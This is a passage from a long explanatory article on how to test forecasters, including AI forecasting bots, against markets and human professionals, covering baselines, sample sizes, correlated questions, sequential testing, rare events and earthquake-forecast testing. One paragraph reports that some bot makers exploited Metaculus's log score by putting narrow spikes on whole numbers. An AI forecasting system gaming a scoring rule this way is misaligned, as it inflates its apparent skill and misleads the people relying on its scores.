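Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system can be judged without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its benchmark in 2024, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because of its high score. The August test probably reused many of the questions that had produced that score. A fair test would score the system named in July on questions it answered afterwards.

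Dominus also describes the baseline as the price the forecasters were "handed", but the test uses the market price on the due date, which is about ten days newer. On 3,175 questions where both are known, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. More systems appear to lose to the newer price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 had an index no higher than copying the newer price would give, compared with 204 for the older one. The newer price is the fairer baseline for a system with web search, which could have looked it up, while the older price is fairer for a model that has only its prompt.

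The figures are otherwise consistent with ForecastBench's documentation, which describes the same difficulty adjustment and ten-day gap. Putting Dominus's edges into the formula gives 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system, matching the leaderboard. Dominus calculated the counts of 442 and zero from the benchmark's public data, and the code is also public.

A forecaster that scores worse than the market can still be useful, because the cause may be overconfidence, which a user can correct. Suppose the market gives every event a 50% chance, while a forecaster gives each one either 5% or 95%, and the outcome it favors happens 70% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.27, worse than the market's 0.25, but changing its 5% forecasts to 30% and its 95% forecasts to 70% would improve its score to 0.21.

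Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured this kind of contribution. Its method first fits the outcomes using the market price alone, then adds a model's forecasts and calculates how much the log score improves. In the example, the improvement is 0.082 per question. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, frontier language models improved the score by about 0.001, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09.

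The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Most of the language model entries were also the institute's own runs with simple prompts. Outside systems that did their own research added slightly more than the others, but Vaticinus Research calls that result fragile. The study is good evidence that a plain model adds little to a liquid market, but weak evidence about the best specialised systems.

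Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as further evidence. The AI system was about as accurate as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse, so their advantage on that meeting was tiny. The Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test covers very few outcomes.

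### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, avoids several of these problems by giving bots and current human forecasters the same questions. In spring 2026, ten professionals forecast 99 of the tournament's scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

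Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions not used in the comparison and taking the top ten, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the comparison questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

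This score measures the bots' edge over the professionals, using the log score. Equal forecasts score zero, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 49.4%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
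| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the last interval in the table is calculated from it. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question is negligible, but the data are also consistent with a lead of about six points for either side. The improvement from spring to summer could also easily be luck (p = 0.784). The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, because the intervals for those two seasons are far apart.

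In July 2026, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". It could no longer make that argument after Wilson published the spring results in September. Those results also partly address the complaint about ForecastBench's old human panel, because the bots came close to professionals who were forecasting at the same time and talking to one another.

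In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Part of the bots' strength therefore comes from combining their forecasts. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

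Bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions in spring, though there were few such questions. The way forecasters submit answers can favour bots here, because a bot sends in a whole distribution by program while a person has to draw one by clicking. Some bot makers used this to exploit the log score by putting narrow spikes on whole numbers. When Metaculus finds a question open to this tactic, it converts the question to a format in which only whole numbers count.

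### Rules for a fair comparison

Forecasters should be compared on the same questions. In the spring tournament, the average score of a bot called futuresearch would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranked it 41st because the ranking uses total scores instead of averages. That discourages bots from skipping questions, but it can't show how futuresearch would have done on the rest. A tester comparing it with another bot should use only the questions that both answered, and check whether either bot could choose which ones to skip.

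The forecasts and the baseline should also date from the same time. On ForecastBench, ten days of extra news improved the market price's Brier score by 0.0076, more than two fifths of the superforecasters' edge. If the tester compares a system's Friday forecast with the previous Monday's price, an apparent edge may come entirely from that week's news. The tester should record the price at the moment of the forecast.

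Giving both sides the same information is harder, because the right rule depends on what the tester wants to know. To test whether a system improves on the market, the tester should let it see the price and measure how much its forecasts improve on that price. Testing how well the system forecasts alone requires withholding the price and blocking the pages that report it. Bastani and colleagues warn that a system with web search may find the market even if the prompt leaves out the price. Questions without a market avoid this problem, but they need a human panel or a base rate as the baseline.

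The tester should name the baseline before seeing any results, because the choice can change how good the forecaster looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, in the bottom half.

The rule for combining forecasts matters just as much. In summer 2026, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Someone who chose the team afterwards could report either a near tie or a clear human win from the same tournament. The plan should therefore state who is in each group, how their forecasts will be combined and, if the baseline is a market, which price will be used.

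## How many outcomes are needed, and the problem of rare events

After naming a baseline in the plan, the tester has to decide how many questions to ask. With too few, the result will mostly reflect luck. The number needed depends on how large the forecaster's edge over the baseline is and how much that edge varies from question to question.

### The variance of the edge

Let b be the baseline's probability, p the forecaster's, q the true chance and o the outcome, 1 or 0. The edge on one question is:

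(b − o)² − (p − o)² = b² − p² − 2o(b − p)

Only the last term depends on the outcome. The variance of o is q(1 − q), and multiplying o by 2(b − p) multiplies its variance by the square of that factor. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show, this gives:

variance of the edge = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing an edge that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To achieve both, the true edge has to be about 2.49 standard errors above zero, so the number of outcomes needed is:

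n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that every event has an even chance and that the forecaster typically disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points. The formula then becomes 0.139 / edge².

| True edge | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of outcomes needed. An edge of 0.02 is already large, since a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right and differed from the market's by 15 percentage points on every question would have an edge of only 0.0225.

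In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, which is not evidence about real AI models, the best system had an edge of 0.0049 after 350 outcomes, with a p-value of 0.18. Detecting an edge that small would take about 5,800 outcomes under the table's assumptions, which include a typical disagreement with the market of 15 points. However, the simulated system's standard error suggests that it differed from the market by only about 7 points, which lowers the formula's estimate to about 1,200 outcomes. Testers should therefore estimate the typical disagreement from a trial run instead of assuming it.

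Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest scoring only the questions on which a system clearly disagrees with the market. This would raise the system's average edge but add almost no evidence, because questions on which the system copies the market price add nothing to the total edge or its variance.

### A tournament of fifty questions

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates how often the worse of two forecasters wins. The simulation drew true probabilities at random between 0 and 1. One forecaster reported them exactly, while the other's forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. In tournaments of 50 independent questions, judged by the log score, the noisier forecaster won 24% of the time. A forecaster with twice as much noise still won 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than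 half the time.

A reader of the post asked whether anyone should care about a difference that 100 questions can't reveal. For some decisions, the difference matters little. If the true chance of frost is 28% and the fruit grower leaves the trees uncovered because of a noisy forecast of 21.5%, the mistake costs $3 a night on average. The same error could be very expensive for someone with more to lose.

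Testers can learn more from the same questions by comparing forecasters question by question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models, all now outdated, on 334 Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 and GPT-4.1 had 0.154, with standard errors of about 0.010 and 0.014. If the two models had answered different questions, the gap of 0.019 would have a standard error of 0.017 and could easily be luck.

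But o3 and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and a surprising outcome worsens both scores. The variance formula applies with GPT-4.1 as the baseline. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be at most 0.10/√334 = 0.0055, and the gap would be clear evidence that o3 was better. o3's lead of 0.003 over o3-pro would still be too small to be clear evidence. Readers can't make this calculation from a table of average scores, so testers should publish the individual forecasts.

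### Questions that share a cause

All these numbers assume independent outcomes. Questions about the same election or war aren't independent, because a system that is right about the shared cause gains on many of them at once. Suppose 350 questions form 35 groups of ten, and the edges on any two questions in a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average edge is then larger by a factor of:

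1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 350 questions count as 350/2.8 = 125 independent ones. Under the assumptions in the table, that is enough to detect an edge of 0.033 but not 0.02.

Writing more questions about the same 35 events would hardly help. With 100 questions in each group, the 3,500 questions would count as 168 independent ones, and no number of extra questions could raise that above 35/0.2 = 175. To match 350 independent questions, the tester would need 98 groups of ten. The problem is just as serious in small sets. If one national swing affected all sixteen Senate races and gave their edges the same correlation, the races would count as four independent questions.

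The correlation depends on the forecasts as well as the events. A system that rates every Democratic candidate above the market price is in effect repeating the same bet. If it rates half of them above the price and half below, a swing to the Democrats improves its score in some races and worsens it in others, so much of the luck cancels. The tester should therefore measure the correlation between the edges rather than between the outcomes. One simple method is to average the edge within each group and treat the 35 averages as the data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, whose calculations assume independence, recommend an adjustment of this kind for rounds with several questions about one event.

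### Checking the results as they arrive

The sample-size formula also assumes that the tester chooses n beforehand and looks at the results only once, but few people who run a live test wait until the end to look. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters and a tester who would stop as soon as an ordinary test gave a significant result. With checks after 150, 300, 450 and 600 outcomes, the tester wrongly declared a winner 12% of the time instead of 5%. In some simulations, the figure reached 15%.

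Henzi and Ziegel's solution is the e-value, which works like a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the baseline is at least as good as the forecaster, choosing stakes so that the money can't grow on average if the claim is true. For the Brier score, let c be the midpoint between the two forecasts. The baseline is at least as good if the true chance is on its side of c. The tester picks a probability r on the forecaster's side and multiplies the money by:

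r / c if the event happens

(1 − r) / (1 − c) if it does not

Suppose the market gives 60% and an AI system gives 80%, so c is 70%, and the tester sets r at 75%. The money grows by 7% if the event happens and shrinks by 17% if it doesn't. The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the true chance is 70%, and below 1 if the true chance is lower.

The tester multiplies the results from successive questions. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This follows from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies to economic forecasts. The tester can therefore check after every outcome and stop when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

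This freedom requires more data. If the true chance in the example were 80% on every question, the money would typically take about 160 questions to reach $20. A test with a fixed number of questions would need about 100 for an 80% chance of detecting the edge. The ordinary test is better when a tournament has a fixed end and nobody will act on early results. E-values suit a leaderboard that never closes, or a hospital's silent trial that the clinical team wants to end as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) constructed e-values for calibration in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. Someone could use them to detect when a system in daily use has become miscalibrated.

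When outcomes are delayed, the tester has bets on questions that are still open. Henzi and Ziegel correct for this by stopping only if the evidence would stay above the threshold however those questions resolve. Multiplying the e-values of related questions would count the same luck several times, but averaging them remains valid. For ten questions about one election, the tester can average the ten e-values, then multiply the result by the average for the next election, as long as the forecasts for the next election are made after the first election's questions have resolved.

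Reaching $20 lets the tester reject the claim that the baseline was at least as good as the forecaster on every question. This shows only that the forecaster was better on some questions.

### When the event is rare

Suppose each factory has a 1% chance of a certain kind of accident each year. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. The first forecaster's edge is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081, and the formula gives about 3,000 outcomes to detect it, including about 30 accidents. The same calculation for the log score gives about 1,650 outcomes. Both numbers rely on a normal approximation, which is rough with so few accidents.

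The log score needs fewer outcomes because the 1% forecaster gets the better log score if accidents happen in more than 0.39% of cases, but gets the better Brier score only if they happen in more than 0.55%. The true rate is 1%, so it takes less data to show that the rate is above 0.39% than to show that it is above 0.55%.

A tester who is sure that one of the two forecasters is exactly right needs far fewer cases. For example, the tester could believe the 1% forecaster if at least two accidents happen in 300 cases, and the 0.1% forecaster otherwise. This rule would be right 80% of the time if the true chance is 1%, and wrong only 4% of the time if it is 0.1%. But the true chance may well be something else, such as 0.4%, and then the rule is little help in choosing between the forecasters.

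Many testers have far fewer than 300 cases. If the true risk is 1% per case, there is a 74% chance that 30 cases will include no accident. Each case without an accident is slightly more likely under a 0.1% forecast than under the correct 1% forecast, so 30 of them favour the wrong forecast by (0.999/0.99)³⁰, or about 1.3 to 1. A single accident would favour the correct forecast by 10 to 1. With only 30 cases, someone who correctly forecasts a 1% risk will therefore usually score slightly worse than a rival who forecasts 0.1%.

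Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, recommend calculating a confidence interval for the average score difference and preferring one forecaster only if the interval excludes zero. If it includes zero, they express no preference, which may mean that the forecasts are about equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart.

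They also point out an awkward property of the Brier score. When the true chance of an event is below 50%, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance of an accident is 1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible scores better on average than one who says 2.5%, although most people would rather rely on the second. Under the log score, the second forecaster does better.

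In a mixed set of questions, the Brier score can hide skill on rare events almost completely. In the earlier example from Paleka and colleagues, modest skill on coin flips improved the score more than perfect foresight on events with a 5% chance. Always forecasting 5% already scores 0.0475 on those events on average, so perfect foresight can improve the score by only that much. For events with a 1% chance, the maximum gain over the base rate is 0.0099. A tester who cares about rare events should score them separately.

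### Judging only the disasters

Most people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict one.

Suppose disasters happen on 10 days out of 1,000. An alarmist gives a 50% chance every day. A careful forecaster gives 10% on 50 days and 0.5% on the other 950, and five disasters happen in each group. Over all 1,000 days, the careful forecaster has a Brier score of 0.009 and the alarmist 0.25. On the ten disaster days alone, the careful forecaster scores 0.90 and the alarmist still scores 0.25. Someone who said 100% every day would have a perfect score on those ten days.

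An honest forecaster who gives a rare event a low probability will look bad if it happens, which is when people are paying attention. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the days before the disaster, the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 in that area was roughly 0.1%. If that was correct, warning the public whenever the risk was that high would produce about 999 false alarms for every earthquake of that size.

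Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in real economic forecasts when they compared four models of US growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. For growth, a model that let volatility change over time had the best log score across all quarters, 0.83 against 1.04 for a simple baseline model (lower is better). On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, it scored worse than the baseline, 2.02 against 1.63. Judging the inflation forecasts only on quarters of high inflation made all four models seem to predict better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

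The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. In simulations where forecasters had very good information, Lerch and colleagues found that the best forecaster also ranked first on the extreme cases. But *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even grouping forecasts by outcome creates a bias. In its example, on days when a shop runs out of strawberries by midday, the demand forecasts will seem too low even if they are calibrated.

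A tester can safely select cases by their forecasts. For example, the tester can look only at days on which some forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, because those forecasts were known before the outcome. The sample then still includes the days when no disaster followed.

### Giving extremes more weight

For forecasts of quantities, threshold-weighted scores focus on extremes without dropping the quiet cases. They modify the continuous ranked probability score by giving each threshold z a weight w(z):

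∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

As before, F(z) is the forecast probability of a result of z or less, and x is the actual result.

Suppose a town floods when its river rises above 5 metres, so the tester sets the weight to 1 above that level and 0 below it. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance that the river will reach 6 metres and a 90% chance that it will stay below 5. An alarmist gives 80% and 20%. On a day without a flood, they score 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.8² = 0.64, where lower is better. If the river reaches 6 metres, they score 0.81 and 0.04. With one flood every ten days, the honest forecaster averages 0.09 and the alarmist 0.58, although the alarmist would have ranked first if only floods were counted.

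Lerch and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew the correct distribution for each outcome, and another, the extremist, shifted that distribution upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored 0.79 and the correct forecaster 0.96, where lower is better. A threshold-weighted score with its weight on the same range gave 0.575 for the extremist and 0.018 for the correct forecaster.

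However, weighting doesn't add data, and Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on ordinary scores at detecting the better forecaster. In the economic data, the weighted scores mostly restored the original ranking, but with weaker statistical evidence. If the threshold is so high that no outcome has reached it, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the extremes, and the forecaster who gave less scores better, as in the thirty quiet cases. In a simulation where extremes were common, raising the threshold made the test more likely to favour the forecaster who underestimated them.

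### What high stakes change

Suppose protecting a factory from the accident costs $20,000 a year, and an accident without protection costs $10 million. Protection is worthwhile if the annual chance of an accident is above 0.2%. A manager who believes the 0.1% forecast will not buy it. If the true chance is 1%, accidents will cost an average of $100,000 a year, $80,000 more than protection.

If both costs were a thousand times larger, the same mistake would cost $80 million a year, but the manager would need just as many outcomes to tell which forecaster to believe. That number depends only on the ratio of the average edge to its standard deviation, and multiplying every edge by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. The Brier comparison would still take about 3,000 outcomes, and thirty quiet years would still favour the wrong forecaster by 1.3 to 1.

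Weighting a score by the stakes can even reduce the evidence. Suppose a set has 99 ordinary questions with a weight of 1 and one vital question with a weight of 100. If the edges are independent and vary equally, the effective number of questions is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

199² / (99 × 1² + 100²) = 3.9

The weighted average describes what matters to the user, but luck on one question largely determines it. It is better to report the unweighted score as evidence of skill and calculate the harm from errors separately.

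### How seismologists test their forecasts

The most developed practice for rare events comes from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes. CSEP grew out of a contest in California. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes how each team used data from before 2006 to forecast the number of earthquakes between 2006 and 2011 in each map cell and magnitude range.

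*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) lists what participants agree on before a test begins: the region, the cells, the magnitude ranges, the input data, the earthquake catalogue that will supply the outcomes, and the scores. Each team must specify its forecast completely, so that nothing is left to interpret later. If a forecast changes over time, the team hands over its program and a testing centre runs it automatically, so the team can't adjust a forecast after a surprising earthquake. An organiser could likewise hold the prompts and code of AI forecasters and run each system itself.

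The cells are so small that most contain no large earthquake for years. The Italian test region has 8,993, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024). CSEP adds up the log scores of all the cells. Its current software, described in *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025), also tests separately whether the total number of earthquakes, their locations and their magnitudes are consistent with the forecast.

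Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so they aren't independent either. Suppose a model forecasts ten earthquakes and twenty happen. If earthquakes were independent, the chance of a count that high would be 0.3%, which would discredit the model. If clustering makes the variance four times as large, the chance is about 8%. The software can allow for this clustering when it tests the total count.

*EarthquakeNPP* (2024) applied CSEP's tests to two neural networks and to ETAS, a standard statistical model of aftershocks. Each model simulated 10,000 earthquake sequences for each day of past data, and the tests compared these with what had happened. The magnitude test applied only to ETAS, because the neural networks didn't forecast magnitudes. An average score for locations and times would not have shown that omission.

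CSEP gets more data by pooling regions. A large earthquake may happen once a century in one region but every few weeks somewhere in the world. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) lists tests in California, Japan, New Zealand, Italy, two parts of the Pacific and the whole world, with forecasts for one day, three months or five years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Zechar, Marzocchi and Wiemer, 2010) reports that the Italian tests began on 1 August 2009 with eighteen forecasts for five or ten years. Pooling works only if a model's skill in one region is evidence of its skill in another, which is a stronger assumption for some models than for others.

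By 2018 the project was testing more than 400 models and versions, and it had settled some disputes. In California, maps based on the locations of past small earthquakes were better at forecasting moderate and strong ones over five to ten years than many models based on faults or ground movement. The official California forecast, which influences building codes and insurance rates, was consistent with the earthquakes of 2007–2016 and did better than most rivals. During major aftershock sequences, models of earthquake clustering gave probabilities hundreds of times more informative than those from models that ignored recent earthquakes. In a two-year global test, a model that combined past earthquakes with ground movement did better than either component alone.

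A score can be fixed in advance and still be flawed. One of CSEP's measures treated forecasters as gamblers who bet on each cell and shared the stakes. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is generally improper, and that the direction of its bias depends on the other forecasts in the contest.

Schorlemmer and colleagues call the lack of data the main limitation of testing earthquake forecasts. One earthquake can refute a model that had ruled it out, but confirming a 50-year forecast could take 50 years. They also cite research showing that tests of earthquake hazard at a single site usually have very little statistical power, and conclude that only forecasts for whole regions can be tested meaningfully. A town's own earthquake record will therefore probably never show whether a model is right about that town, even if the model can be tested across the region.

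## Decisions that are taken only once

Seismologists can pool regions until they have enough earthquakes to score their forecasts, but a government deciding whether to sign a particular treaty has a single case and will see at most one outcome.

### What one outcome shows

Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by that summer. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 of its AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

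In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

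Suppose a rival forecaster had said 50%. The event was ten times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the 5% forecast. This number, the likelihood ratio, is all that the outcome adds to the comparison. A reader multiplies it by the odds they gave the rival beforehand:

odds after = odds before × (0.50 / 0.05)

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the rival by 10 to 1. Someone who had favoured the 5% forecasters by 20 to 1, because of a long record, should still favour them by 2 to 1. Even a rival who had been certain of a solution would gain only a factor of 20. If the year had ended without a solution, the 5% forecast would have gained a factor of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Four independent questions with the same two forecasts and no event would therefore give a factor of 1.9⁴, or about 13, which outweighs the factor of 10 from the one surprise.

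The Riemann proof doesn't add a second factor of ten. One solved problem was enough to resolve the question as Yes, and the September result had already done that. Any sensible forecaster would then have raised their estimate of the chance of another solution.

The calculation also assumes that the 5% referred to a solution and not to official recognition of one. Alexander doesn't give the wording or name the forecasters, and similar questions differ a lot. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a version from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which "solved" means that the Clay institute has accepted the solution. That requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Neither of the 2026 solutions can meet that rule before late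 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents, though not as subject experts, and Alpöge guided Claude. The resolver may therefore have to decide how much human help the word "independently" allows.

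The same forecast can therefore score badly or well, depending on which question it answered. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a member of the LEAP panel calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". The forecast's Brier score is 0.86 if the question was whether AI would find a solution. If it was the panel's question, which will resolve No, the score will be 0.005.

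### Choosing the record that applies

Anyone who applies a forecasting record on routine questions to one unusual decision has to say which past cases resemble that decision. This raises the reference class problem, which is that every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

For the Millennium problems, one reference class is the period since the prize began. One solution in 25 years suggests a chance of about 4% a year that another problem will be solved. Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prize, roughly 100 years on average. A second class therefore counts all the years the seven problems have been open. One solution in about 700 problem-years suggests a chance of less than 1% a year that any of the remaining six will be solved. A third class is AI's progress on difficult mathematics. By Todd's account, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very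 hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That suggested a much higher chance, but nobody could say how much higher, and Mayland admitted that he didn't know whether such tests were relevant.

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to judge how seriously to take him. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030, half of Mayland's figure. Mayland suggested that some of them hadn't seen the remark or had given more weight to the Clay rules.

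Even a well-chosen record may come from conditions that no longer hold. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which made those forecasts too conservative. Superforecasters were further off in the same direction. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the figure had reached $100 billion by July. AI company leaders, who had an obvious interest in optimism, were closer. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by assuming that events these leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months.

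### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether near-term accuracy carries over to larger questions. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The questions ranged from events in the next few years to the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve.

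The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so both formulas did well. The median of all the participants' forecasts did better than the individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

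The two groups' forecasts about AI differed. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three language and mathematics benchmarks, and to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
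| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the true ratio is smaller. If the outcomes always occurred together, the combined ratio would be about 3.7 to 1, the ratio for the least likely of them. Either figure is evidence for trusting these experts more than superforecasters on AI progress, but not for trusting experts in general, because on climate technology both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

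The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Skill at short-range forecasting may still help with long-range questions. A score from 38 questions includes a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The result also can't show who is right about 2100. If better forecasters had been more worried, that would have been a reason to take the worry more seriously, but the tournament gave no reason to take it more or less seriously.

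### Why rely on a record at all

One reason to rely on a forecaster's record is that most of the questions in it were also about single events. OpenAI's first stock-market listing can happen only once, and no election is quite like another. But for each question the forecaster has to find a base rate, weigh the news and settle on a number. Doing that well on 300 different questions is some evidence of being able to do it on the next. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes the study Tabarrok quotes, which used a million resolved questions with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' skill therefore extended across subjects and beyond short-term questions, although the study also found the biases in highly consequential areas.

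The alternatives to a forecaster with a record are often worse. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Even for AI, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. People can also call a question unusual because they dislike the answer, as Alexander worried he was doing when he set aside the low forecasts for a US–China treaty.

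The case against relying on AI forecasts for one-time decisions is that AI systems have built their track records mostly on questions such as who will win the next election. Astral Codex Ten argues that it would be foolish to doubt them on those questions, but that there is much less evidence of how well they forecast long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Bots and professional forecasters may now perform equally well in Wilson's tournaments, but they could still share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would not protect against error.

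A user can allow for this by estimating the chance that the record applies. Suppose a system gives a disaster a 1% chance. The user thinks there is one chance in five that the question is outside the range where the system is reliable, and in that case would put the risk at 10%. The user's own probability should be:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Two of the 2.8 points come from the chance that the record doesn't apply. If precautions are worthwhile above 2%, the user should take them despite the system's 1% forecast. The one-in-five chance that the record doesn't apply is a guess, but using the forecast unadjusted amounts to guessing that this chance is zero. The adjustment nearly triples the 1% forecast, but it would matter much less for a forecast near the middle of the scale. If the system had forecast 40% and the user's fallback were 50%, the result would be 42%.

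### The missing branch

Decisions usually need conditional forecasts, one for each action. For example, a system might forecast a 50% chance that a company makes a profit if it launches a product in Spain, and a 10% chance if it launches in Sweden. If the company can launch in only one country, only one of the forecasts will resolve.

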